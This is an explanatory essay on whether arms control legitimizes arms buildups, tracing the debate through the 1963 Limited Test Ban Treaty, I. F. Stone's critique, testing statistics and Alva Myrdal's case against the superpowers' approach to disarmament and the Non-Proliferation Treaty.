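# Critiques of arms control as legitimizing arms buildups, from the 1963 test ban to AI

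## Arms control, disarmament and the charge of legitimation

Arms control is the practice by which rival states limit their weapons while they remain rivals. The best-known examples are the Cold War treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear tests, missile defences and long-range missiles. For much of the period in which they signed these treaties, both governments kept adding nuclear weapons to their arsenals. Defenders of arms control hold that the buildup would have been larger and more dangerous without the treaties. Since the 1960s, campaigners for disarmament have replied with the legitimation charge, which is that such agreements make a continuing buildup look acceptable and so help it go on. The strategist Colin Gray, who favoured strong nuclear forces, made a different criticism. He argued that rivals hostile enough to need arms control cannot agree on any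 that matters. Both criticisms now bear on artificial intelligence, where some propose that rival powers race on capability and cooperate on safety.

### Definitions and aims

Arms control here means agreed or tacit limits on weapons between adversaries that lower the risk, damage or cost of war, whether the number of weapons falls, stays level or rises. Disarmament means reducing weapons towards abolition, as a goal in itself. According to Larsen's *An Introduction to Arms Control* (2002), the Australian international relations scholar Hedley Bull drew much the same distinction. For Bull, disarmament reduces or abolishes weapons, while arms control is restraint on armaments policy as a whole, including what kinds of weapon states develop and how they use them. The global conventions against chemical and biological weapons do both. The Antarctic agreement of 1959 was only arms control, because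 it kept weapons out of a continent where there was little to remove. The mathematician Donald Brennan, guest editor of the *Daedalus* special issue *Arms Control* (1960), thought it "rather insubstantial".

Arms control does not need a treaty either. Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), the economist Thomas Schelling counted the pause as arms control, since each side held back because it expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too.

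Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the field its usual list of aims in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms control should make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Bull's list, which Larsen sets beside theirs, also includes security and saving money, but it replaces limiting damage with the moral aim of stopping preparations for war because they are wrong. That difference became important later because a government can pursue all three of Schelling and Halperin's aims without conceding that its weapons are objectionable.

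None of those three aims requires fewer weapons, as the theorists acknowledged. Brennan wrote that the concept allowed an increase in certain weapons if national or world security required it. Schelling thought it an open question whether the United States should be negotiating with its enemies for "more arms, less arms, different kinds of arms", and warned that the new approach could cost more than the old arms policy. He also acknowledged that measures against surprise attack exist to preserve a nuclear striking force, which makes them hard to present as steps towards disarmament.

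The aims can also conflict. Schelling pointed out that weapons able to kill civilians but unable to hit the enemy's missiles have a kind of virtue, because they give neither side a reason to strike first. They lower the risk of war but would not protect civilians if war came. In practice, Larsen writes, reducing the risk of war came to overshadow the other two aims. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought these priorities were wrong. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, he considered a war between the superpowers already very improbable, believed that only very small arsenals would limit its destruction, and valued arms control mostly for the money it could save.

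### Launchers, warheads and the first strike

A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or mobile platform that fires a missile. A warhead is the nuclear explosive the missile carries. Early long-range missiles carried one warhead each. MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) allow one missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. A first strike is an attempt to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them.

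Suppose two rivals have equal forces, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys it 80% of the time. Two warheads aimed at it destroy it 96% of the time, because it survives only if both fail (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). These figures are hypothetical. The table gives the average result of a first strike.

| Force on each side | Attacker fires | Victim has left | Attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 silo missiles, 1 warhead each | 100 missiles, one warhead per silo | 20 missiles, 20 warheads | nothing |
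| 100 silo missiles, 10 warheads each | 20 missiles, two warheads per silo | 4 missiles, 40 warheads | 80 missiles, 800 warheads |
| 50 silo and 50 submarine missiles, 10 warheads each | 10 missiles, two warheads per silo | 52 missiles, 520 warheads | 90 missiles, 900 warheads |
| 50 silo missiles, 10 warheads each | 10 missiles, two warheads per silo | 2 missiles, 20 warheads | 40 missiles, 400 warheads |

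If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses all its missiles and still faces 20 surviving enemy missiles. If each carries ten, one missile can attack five silos, and whoever fires first has the advantage. Each government knows what the other could do, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire before it loses its silos, even if neither wants a war. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Putting missiles on submarines removes most of the incentive to fire first, assuming the attacker cannot find the submarines.

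Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by rushing to build more weapons. The idea came from physics. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* describes how American experts likened deterrence to an equilibrium that either recovers from a disturbance or tips into war. The part about building more weapons rests on a theory of arms races in which each side arms against what the other might do. Robert McNamara, US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, called this an "action-reaction phenomenon", a phrase quoted in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*.

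Two comparisons in the table illustrate much of the later dispute. A treaty that limited each side to 100 launchers would permit every force in the first three rows, although those in the second and third have ten times as many warheads as those in the first. Anyone who judges arms control by the size of the arsenal will call such a treaty a failure or a fraud. The fourth row shows the forces in the third after both sides have scrapped their submarines. This halves both launchers and warheads, but it gives each side an incentive to strike first. Schelling's school had this sort of result in mind when it refused to judge arms control by whether it reduced the number of weapons.

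Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, records the view that nuclear weapons keep the peace by themselves, so fine adjustments to the balance are largely unnecessary. On that view, the 40 warheads left in the second row are enough to deter an attacker. Other critics doubt that weapons divide neatly into stabilizing and destabilizing ones.

### The two critiques

Disarmers argue that arms control manages the arms race without addressing its causes. Maurer traces this position to a theory that arms manufacturers, armed services and the habits of thought they spread push states towards war. On that theory, an agreement that keeps those organizations in business under new rules leaves the problem in place and gives them official approval. The dispute is as old as the field. The Daedalus issue included an essay by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm in favour of unilateral disarmament, and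 Larsen writes that many in the disarmament camp saw Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause. The Swedish negotiator Alva Myrdal later made the fullest statement of the charge. As Maurer notes, however, disarmers often support limited agreements that they can regard as part of a longer programme for dismantling weapons. They object to limited agreements that do not lead to further disarmament.

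Gray argued that political hostility makes governments arm and also stops them from agreeing to anything that would seriously constrain them. When the hostility fades, agreement becomes easy and loses most of its point. Gray called this the arms control paradox, and Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*, quotes his conclusion that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant" in a tribute to him. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the American think tank that Payne co-founded, restated the argument this August. Better support comes from Jervis, who was outside Gray's circle. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, he disputed Gray's view of crises but judged that the unprecedented progress of arms control under Mikhail Gorbachev owed more to change inside the Soviet Union than to clever proposals or shifts in the balance of power.

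The founders of arms control had rejected Gray's premise before he stated it. Schelling argued that rivals who distrust each other completely still share an interest in avoiding accidental war, and that they may find it easier to reach an understanding if they admit the distrust. Another reply, based on experience and stated in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), is that restraint in arms can itself help create better relations, so the influence runs in both directions. Jervis's observation about Gorbachev is compatible with this, though it suggests that in the 1980s relations influenced arms more than arms influenced relations.

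The two critiques can both be true. Suppose two hostile states sign a treaty that caps a weapon neither was going to build in larger numbers. Gray would correctly say that the treaty restrained nobody. A disarmer would say that legislators in both capitals can now vote for the next weapon with an easier conscience, and could also be right. Both critiques can hold only if an agreement that fails to restrain the rival can still change opinion at home, because an agreement with no effects at all could not legitimize anything.

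Gray's successors do believe that agreements have effects at home. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, warns that wishful thinking about agreement with Russia and China will delay the modernization of American nuclear forces. Gallagher describes an earlier version of this worry among opponents of the 1970s treaties, including the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group, who claimed that Moscow was using arms control to "lull" the West. Disarmers also say that treaties lull people, but they mean that the public stops opposing weapons, whereas Trachtenberg fears that it stops paying for them. Both effects may occur at once in different groups, but only one can dominate a country's weapons budget after a given treaty, and budget records can be used to check which one did.

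The two sides draw opposite policy conclusions. Trachtenberg wants the United States to give up the hope of meaningful limits, modernize its nuclear forces and build President Trump's "Golden Dome" missile defence. Disarmers want deep cuts or outright bans, backed by enough public pressure that governments cannot stop at a gesture. They disagree mostly about what a rival's arsenal responds to. If buildups are driven mainly by action and reaction, as McNamara argued, restraint by one side may draw restraint from the other. Gray attacked that theory in a 1976 book, and Payne cites in his support Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, who said of the Soviet Union in 1979: "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build".

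### What would count as evidence

The legitimation charge is that an agreement makes a buildup look acceptable and that the buildup therefore goes further. An arsenal that grows while a treaty is in force proves neither claim. The charge becomes testable once it is broken into the separate ways an agreement might help a buildup.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Diversion:** competition moves from what an agreement limits to what it leaves free. | Work on the unlimited weapon speeds up after signature, and planners give the agreement as a reason. | The work was already on the same schedule before the talks. |
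| **Ceiling as target:** governments treat a treaty maximum as the level a force ought to reach. | A side below the limit builds up to it, or officials cite the limit to justify purchases. | Forces stay below the limit, or earlier plans went beyond it. |
| **Ratification price:** a government promises weapons spending to officers or legislators in return for their support. | A dated promise, followed by money that earlier budgets did not contain. | The same sums appear in plans from before the bargain. |
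| **Bargaining chip:** officials defend a weapon programme as something to trade away in negotiations. | A programme with weak military support wins funds for the sake of the talks and outlives them. | The programme ends in exchange for a real concession. |
| **Demobilization:** public pressure for disarmament drains away once governments have signed. | Membership, donations and protest fall soon after signature while the weapons programmes continue. | The decline began earlier, or campaigners used the agreement to win more. |
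| **Joint management:** rivals use an agreement to preserve their shared lead over other states. | The limits bind latecomers harder than the leaders, and negotiating records show that the leaders intended it. | The leaders give up part of their own lead, or other states sought the agreement for their own security. |

Any of these can be true of an agreement that still did more good than harm. Suppose that each side's warheads rise from 1,000 to 2,000 under a treaty on launchers. If each side would have reached 3,000 without the treaty, diversion occurred but the treaty still slowed the race. If each would have stopped at 1,500, the treaty made the buildup larger, as the disarmers argue. Choosing between these conclusions requires an estimate of the counterfactual, what would have happened without the treaty, which nobody can observe. The nearest substitute is force plans and budgets from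 before the talks, though governments sometimes inflate such plans to have something to give up.

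## The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty and underground testing

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it took effect on 10 October. It was the first agreement to regulate the US-Soviet nuclear competition, and critics soon argued that it helped that competition continue. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground explosions remained legal as long as no radioactive debris left the territory of the country that set them off. The treaty did not limit the number or size of underground tests, or the weapons a country could have.

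Fallout had put governments under pressure to stop testing. In 1954 an American test called Bravo exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what its designers had expected. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, describe a military study that found the explosion had contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. The fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Later the radioactive isotope strontium-90 turned up in milk, and parents who had paid little attention to missiles began to worry about tests.

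### The dispute over inspections

Both governments said they wanted to ban every test, but underground tests were hard to detect. Distant instruments can easily pick up an explosion in the air, whereas an underground explosion reaches them mainly as a tremor, and the tremor from a small explosion looks much like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, regarded inspectors as spies, and he wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak his country's position was. He had some grounds for suspicion, since American officials valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

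The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* reports that in 1961 Washington asked for between 12 and 20 inspections a year while Moscow offered three, and that by 1963 President Kennedy had come down to seven. Some participants thought five was the logical compromise. According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy had privately authorized his chief arms control official to accept five, but the Soviet side would not go above three. According to the Academies, neither leader felt secure enough at home to propose the final step, and Kennedy feared the military, the weapons laboratories and influential members of Congress.

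An American mistake made agreement on a test ban harder. In January 1959 the US delegation announced that, according to new data, underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than experts from both sides had thought. Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and their work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

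On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and accepted a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He had previously rejected such a ban because it allowed underground testing. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days.

### The four safeguards

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, could probably have denied him that majority by testifying against the treaty. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could stay ahead in every area of nuclear weapons technology only by testing "in all environments". On 12 August, a week after the signing, they accepted the treaty on four conditions, to which the administration formally agreed:

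1. an aggressive, continuing programme of underground tests to improve American weapons;
2. modern weapons laboratories, with enough work to attract and keep good scientists;
3. the facilities to resume atmospheric testing promptly;
4. better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

General Maxwell Taylor, the Chiefs' chairman, then told the Senate the treaty's military disadvantages were not serious enough to make it unacceptable. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation in Moscow, later said the Chiefs had charged a "high price".

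The safeguards are a clear case of a concession made to win ratification, because the promise can be dated and spending followed it. A similar bargain accompanied New START in 2010. The third safeguard alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993, Burr and Montford report. It is harder to tell how much of the spending was new. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested the weapons, had drawn up a plan for keeping test sites ready in February 1963, before Kennedy settled for a limited treaty. But that plan was also partly a way to win the Chiefs and the laboratories over to a test ban. It is also unclear whether Kennedy needed to promise all the safeguards. He had 14 votes to spare, but nobody knows how many of the 80 senators who voted for the treaty did so because the Chiefs supported it.

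Defense Secretary McNamara gave the senators a more positive reason to approve the treaty. He said that underground testing was harder and more expensive and that the United States had more experience with it, so the treaty would slow Soviet progress and "prolong the duration of our technological superiority". He added that a comprehensive ban with proper inspection would do this even better. McNamara had made a similar argument privately in July 1962, when he advised Kennedy that a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States because it already led in small, powerful warheads. When the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, complained about the 1963 treaty, McNamara privately assured him that it would leave the Americans with technology the Soviets would "never be able to obtain".

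### Stone's argument

The journalist I. F. Stone made the case against the treaty in The New York Review of Books in May 1970, when the superpowers had just begun talks in Vienna on limiting long-range missiles. He thought those talks could and should have started seven years earlier. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and the treaty had improved relations between them. Khrushchev wanted to go further. He proposed a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, suggested freezing or cutting military budgets, and raised the possibility of troop reductions in Germany. The response to these proposals was a noncommittal paragraph in the communiqué.

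Instead, Stone argued, the arms race moved underground and grew, turning what had looked like a minor loophole into "an enormous cavern". Engineers learned to do underground almost everything that scientists had once thought possible only in the open air, including developing warheads for missile defence and for missiles that carry several warheads.

To win ratification, he wrote, the administration sold the treaty "not as a victory against the arms race but as a victory in it". He compared the safeguards to a treaty between the military and the White House, and thought them more significant than the treaty with Moscow. At the same hearings McNamara announced that the United States would go from more than 500 missiles to over 1,700 by 1966, and he told a senator that the treaty should have no important influence on the budget. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, expected the treaty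 to increase military spending. Senator George McGovern complained during the debate that a casual observer might think the Senate was approving the treaty "so that we can accelerate the arms race".

Finally, Stone explained why so few people objected. The campaign against testing had succeeded by warning parents that fallout might give their children cancer. Once testing moved underground, that danger went away and the campaign lost most of its support. The danger of nuclear war remained, but it was too large and familiar to hold people's attention.

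Declassified documents support much of Stone's account of the negotiations. At the first meeting in Moscow, Khrushchev set out a broad programme, and the Western envoys listened politely and then returned to testing. But Stone went too far in assuming that Kennedy wanted only a narrow bargain. Kennedy had told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to seek a comprehensive ban first, although by then both sides expected a limited one. The State Department resisted the non-aggression pact because it would divide NATO over the status of Germany. Talks on other subjects also continued. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that by the end of 1963 the two governments had the outlines of an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, which became part of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

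The goal of 1,700 missiles is weak evidence that the treaty legitimized a buildup. Stone himself wrote that the administration had set it in the autumn of 1961, almost two years before the treaty. The treaty may have made the goal easier to defend, but did not raise it.

### Testing before and after

Stone had telephoned the Atomic Energy Commission for figures. Its press officer told him that the United States had carried out 98 tests before the treaty and 210 since, more than twice as many in seven years as in the previous eighteen. He correctly suspected that the Commission was concealing tests, but the pre-treaty figure was further off than the later one. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, which uses Energy Department data, shows 300 American tests by the end of 1962 and 275 from 1964 to 1969.

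Comparing periods of equal length is fairer. The table uses yearly counts from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reported in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, and leaves out 1963 because the treaty was signed partway through that year. The atmospheric figures include a few underwater tests.

| | 1954–62 | 1964–72 |
|---|---|---|
| US, atmospheric | 169 | 0 |
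| US, underground | 88 | 365 |
| **US total** | **257** | **365** |
| Soviet, atmospheric | 211 | 0 |
| Soviet, underground | 2 | 157 |
| **Soviet total** | **213** | **157** |
| **Both countries** | **470** | **522** |

American testing rose by about 40% and Soviet testing fell by about a quarter. This fits McNamara's prediction that the treaty would slow the Soviets more than the Americans. Stone's claim that the total volume of testing increased depends on the years chosen. The combined total rises by 11% when nine-year periods are compared, but falls from 403 to 369 between 1957–62 and 1964–69. The earlier period in each comparison includes almost three years, from November 1958 to September 1961, when neither country tested. The counts also include explosions for civilian purposes such as excavation. The Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Weapons Tests, 1945-1998* puts these at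 27 American and 116 Soviet in total.

The Soviet figures are the plainest evidence that the treaty diverted testing underground, since Moscow had carried out only two underground tests before it. The American case is less simple. The United States had already conducted 57 underground tests in 1962, more than in any later year, so the treaty did not start the American programme, but it did influence its purpose. In August 1963, the month of the signing, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing higher-yield underground tests, according to the U.S. State Department.

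The yields of underground tests did rise. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2000) lists 104 kilotons for Sedan, a buried explosion in July 1962. From 1964 to early 1976, the highest yield category in official American announcements was 200 to 1,000 kilotons, and Stone dated the first American underground tests in the megaton range to about 1968. These tests were still small compared with the largest atmospheric ones. The Soviet Union exploded a device of about 57 megatons in 1961, and neither country tested anything of that size after 1963.

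McNamara predicted in a 1962 memorandum that a comprehensive ban would slow gains in explosive power for a given weight, which make it practical to put several warheads on one missile. Stone was right that, compared with such a ban, the underground exemption allowed an important part of the arms race to continue. But the treaty still constrained both sides more than unrestricted testing would have, and representatives of the weapons laboratories complained to the Senate about the technical limits of working underground.

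The next limit on testing, agreed in 1974 by President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, was looser still. It banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Academies attribute the choice partly to the need for a quick, uncontroversial agreement to sign at a summit. The weapons laboratories treated the limit as a target and wanted to test as close to it as possible, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight breaches a year would not count as violations. Some supporters of a comprehensive ban feared that the limit would delay it.

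### Public pressure after the treaty

Stone's claim about demobilization has support from people who favour arms control. In *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, written for the Arms Control Association, Kimball and Boese conclude that the treaty unexpectedly weakened public pressure and government efforts for a comprehensive test ban and other agreements, because it removed the most visible and objectionable part of the arms race. The National Academies reach the same conclusion and add that governments made little serious effort to ban all tests until 1977.

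This is good evidence that pressure fell, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused the fall. Stone offered no figures for the membership or income of disarmament groups, and the Vietnam War soon gave American peace campaigners a more urgent cause. Some pressure also remained. The treaty's preamble commits its parties to seek an end to all nuclear tests, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty repeats the commitment. A 1973 resolution before the US Senate, supported by 33 senators, quoted this commitment, and states without nuclear weapons cited it against both superpowers in 1975 and 1980. Even so, governments did not conclude a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

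A further difficulty for Stone is that public pressure did not secure a comprehensive ban even at its height, from 1958 to 1963. He could answer that by 1963 the two sides were only a few inspections a year apart, so another year or two of fallout and protest might have closed the gap. This is plausible, but campaigners would have had to accept more fallout for a chance at a better treaty.

The Joint Chiefs feared that "euphoria" over the treaty would erode the vigilance needed for the Cold War, and McNamara warned senators against cutting military budgets out of a false sense of security. But the treaty reassured people who might have opposed nuclear weapons far more than those who funded them, and the nuclear forces grew. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing published as *To Promote Negotiations for Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1973), Senator Edward Kennedy, the late president's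 brother, testified that the United States had spent more than $2.7 billion on testing in ten years. American deliverable warheads had grown from 1,830 to 5,900 and Soviet ones from 210 to 2,200.

### Fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons

Defenders of the treaty point first to public health. American and Soviet atmospheric tests fell from 380 in the nine years before 1963 to none afterwards. A US government study completed in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from 1950s tests to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, so continued testing would probably have killed more people. Burr and Montford call the treaty an important public health success, but also write that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. Both judgments can be true, and Stone's essay gives too little weight to the health benefit.

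The proliferation argument for the treaty is weaker. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he hoped a test ban would hinder them. But in February 1963 the government's arms control agency concluded that a test ban would not be a significant obstacle in itself, though it would improve the chances of other measures. The limited treaty was an even weaker obstacle, because a new nuclear state could test underground. Some advisers nevertheless thought it "worth a try".

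Stone accepted that the treaty made it harder for other states to acquire the bomb, and saw this as a benefit to the two leading members of a "world atomic oligopoly". The documents strongly support this claim of joint management as far as motives are concerned. Harriman had instructions to find out whether Moscow might act with Washington against the Chinese nuclear programme, though Khrushchev did not respond to his hints. Harriman also believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing, and Moscow worried about a West German bomb. But many governments without nuclear weapons had campaigned for an end to testing, and more than 100 countries signed, so the superpowers were not imposing the ban on an unwilling world.

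China and France refused to sign and called the treaty hypocritical. China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France carried out about 50 in the South Pacific. West Germany signed and never built a bomb, though probably more because of its place in NATO and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty than because of the ban on atmospheric tests.

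## Alva Myrdal and the disarmament case against arms control

The Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal extended Stone's criticism of a single treaty to the whole record of arms control since 1963. She argued that the United States and the Soviet Union mostly agreed to measures that required little of them, while they kept competing with each other and restricted everyone else. Advocates of disarmament like her judged that record against a promise both governments had made in 1961.

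### The promise of 1961

On 20 September 1961 the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, issued joint principles for "general and complete disarmament". Each state would keep only the non-nuclear forces it needed for order at home and would supply troops to a United Nations peace force. States would eliminate all other forces and weapons in timed stages, under international inspection, with the cuts balanced so that no country gained an advantage at any stage. Governments could agree on smaller measures first, provided these formed part of the full programme. The UN General Assembly unanimously welcomed the principles that December.

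The two governments already disagreed about inspection. McCloy wanted inspectors to count the weapons a country kept as well as those it destroyed, since otherwise it could hide some. Zorin called that espionage. In 1962 they published rival draft treaties, which also differed on the peace force. The Americans wanted standing UN troops and the Soviets wanted national contingents. Myrdal (1967), in *New Roads to Disarmament*, thought a compromise on the force would be easy, but she saw in both drafts a "Great Power reluctance to give up its own superior status". Probably neither government expected to carry out its plan, so disarmers had lost a public commitment more than an attainable treaty.

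The commitment still mattered because it gave them a standard for judging smaller agreements. In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, written in the mid-1970s, the peace researcher Marek Thee complained that governments had reduced the idea of disarmament to "partial measures of marginal value". He argued that such measures gave the public a false sense of security and made the buildup legal in the areas that mattered most to the military. By his account, the negotiations had not led to the destruction of a single nuclear warhead or missile.

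### What Myrdal saw in Geneva

Myrdal led the Swedish delegation to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva from 1962 to 1973. The committee included the United States and its allies, the Soviet Union and its allies, and eight neutral or non-aligned countries: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. Sweden had its own stake in the talks because its defence scientists had been researching a nuclear bomb since the 1940s. Myrdal opposed building one because it would make Sweden a target and encourage other countries to build their own.

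Myrdal was less utopian than the label "disarmer" suggests. *Alva Myrdal, Research, and Nuclear Disarmament*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes a negotiator who relied on research and preferred achievable goals to slogans. In her 1967 paper, she put general and complete disarmament in "the most distant future" and called world federation utterly unrealistic. She thought "disarmament" was the wrong word for the proposals then under discussion, because they would only freeze weapons at existing levels. But she disliked "arms control" even more, and wrote that the term should be "outlawed" because it implied that somebody was doing the controlling. Academic critics of the language of arms control took up similar themes in the 1980s.

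Her argument about the superpowers rested on a comparison of four proposals before the committee:

- a non-proliferation treaty, to freeze the number of nuclear states at five;
- a complete test ban, to freeze the quality of their weapons;
- a halt to making fissile material (the uranium and plutonium in warheads), to freeze the quantity;
- limits on long-range missiles and missile defences, to freeze the means of delivery.

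Unlike the test ban, the production halt and the missile limits, the non-proliferation treaty did not require the nuclear powers to give anything up, and it was the only proposal the superpowers actively promoted. They had spent nine months negotiating it privately with their European allies while the committee waited. Myrdal feared that a treaty that left them "unhampered" would tempt them to begin a new phase of the arms race, and thought their recent decisions to deploy missile defences might already be the start of one.

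Myrdal considered the test ban the most urgent measure. Both superpowers already had more weapons than they could use, so they were now competing over quality, which depended on testing. Given this surplus, the production halt should have been easy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had an inspection system that could monitor it. She blamed the West for tying the halt to a cut in existing stocks, in the ratio of 60 to 40 between the United States and the Soviet Union, which invited a quarrel over whose stock was larger.

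Myrdal also proposed a different order of work. Nuclear states would first promise not to hand over weapons, and other states would promise not to accept them. Countries could still build their own bombs, so negotiators would close that gap at once with a test ban and a production halt, which would bind everybody. She reported that countries capable of building a bomb were less reluctant to sign these than a non-proliferation pledge, and called the superpowers' choice of priority a "riddle".

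Myrdal claimed too much for this plan. She thought it beyond dispute that a test ban and a production halt would stop more countries from building nuclear weapons, yet South Africa later built six bombs without a full-scale test. A production halt with inspections would have been a much stronger barrier, but governments have never agreed on one. If the non-proliferation treaty had waited for that and a complete test ban, countries would have remained free to build bombs for decades.

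### The game of disarmament

Myrdal set out the full charge in *The Game of Disarmament: How the United States and Russia Run the Arms Race* (1976). The British scholar Mary Kaldor, who began her career at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) when Myrdal headed it, explains in *The relevance of Alva Myrdal to our current conundrum* (2026) that the title refers to disarmament being a game to the superpowers but deadly real for everyone else. Kaldor's favourite of Myrdal's images is of two Vikings bound together by a belt and destined to fight a duel.

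On this view the superpowers were enemies who shared an interest in continuing their contest on terms that excluded others. According to the Kirkus review of *The Game of Disarmament*, Myrdal held them equally responsible for the danger of nuclear war, although she also thought the United States had started the buildup and wrecked several chances for disarmament. Much of her evidence for this shared interest came from Europe, where NATO planned for a "limited" nuclear war that would have destroyed the continent while both superpowers hoped their own territory would be spared. Her proposals included a unilateral American gesture of disarmament, binding controls on nuclear weapons, and the abolition of chemical and biological weapons. She expected the non-aligned countries to supply the pressure for disarmament.

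She also tried to show that most of the weapons served no purpose. In her Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence*, Myrdal (1982) drew on the book to recall that General Maxwell Taylor had advised President Kennedy that 100 to 200 long-range missiles would be enough. Later experts usually settled on about 400. She argued that anything beyond that only increased instability. This is a strong argument against the size of the arsenals, but it only partly shows what should replace them, because whether 400 missiles are enough depends on how many would survive a first strike.

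Myrdal's charge that the superpowers colluded is harder to establish than her charge that they armed to excess. Two governments that refuse to disarm because they distrust each other can look much as if they were conspiring. Myrdal also gave little weight to the difference between open and secretive societies, though Soviet secrecy had been one of the main obstacles to a complete test ban.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

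Myrdal's best example was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defined nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections. In return they gained access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations.

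According to Lottaz and Iwama's *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*, neutral Ireland, not the superpowers, began the push for nuclear nonproliferation at the United Nations in 1958. An Irish resolution passed unanimously in 1961, but little happened until 1965, when Sweden and India promoted another that set five principles for a treaty. According to *Alva Myrdal* (2022), a biographical preface, these included a balance of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the treaty was to be a step towards general and complete disarmament.

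The final text met these demands only in part.

| What non-aligned states asked for | What the treaty contains |
|---|---|
| A complete test ban | A reference in the preamble to the 1963 pledge to seek one |
| A halt to making fissile material for weapons | No specific duty |
| A freeze on missiles and missile defences | No specific duty |
| Inspection of nuclear exports to every country (a Swedish proposal) | Inspection of exports to non-nuclear states only |
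| Freedom to create regional nuclear-free zones | Article VII, which protects that freedom |
| A step towards general and complete disarmament | Article VI, a promise by all members to negotiate |

Article VI commits members "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament. It also mentions a treaty on general and complete disarmament, so the 1961 goal survived as a subject for future talks. The article names no specific measures and sets no deadline. But the superpowers had wanted a treaty that dealt only with the spread of weapons, and pressure from the neutral states helped get the article included.

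Myrdal's objection was partly moral. In a 1966 speech quoted in the Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order*, she asked why, if there was to be an eleventh commandment against nuclear weapons, it should "only be valid for some." She rejected the inference that states demanding equal duties secretly wanted the bomb. She also saw that the same promise not to acquire nuclear weapons carried different risks for different countries. India faced a nuclear-armed China, and the treaty offered it no guarantee of protection. India, which had helped to write the principles of 1965, refused to join and exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

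### Replies and restatements

Hedley Bull had challenged the goal of total disarmament in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961). He argued that no treaty could remove people's capacity for organized violence and that disarmament could at most make weapons fewer and more primitive. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977) he defended a special role for great powers, arguing that they can contribute to international order by managing their relations with one another and using their strength to give some direction to other states. He had written in 1976 that the superpowers' arms control also served to preserve their dominance, but he thought great powers could keep their special rights only while other states accepted those rights.

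Bull's reply answers Myrdal's claim about inequality better than her claim about the arms race. Smaller countries might reasonably accept unequal rights in return for a lower risk of nuclear war, but they have less reason to do so if the privileged states use their freedom to make such a war more destructive.

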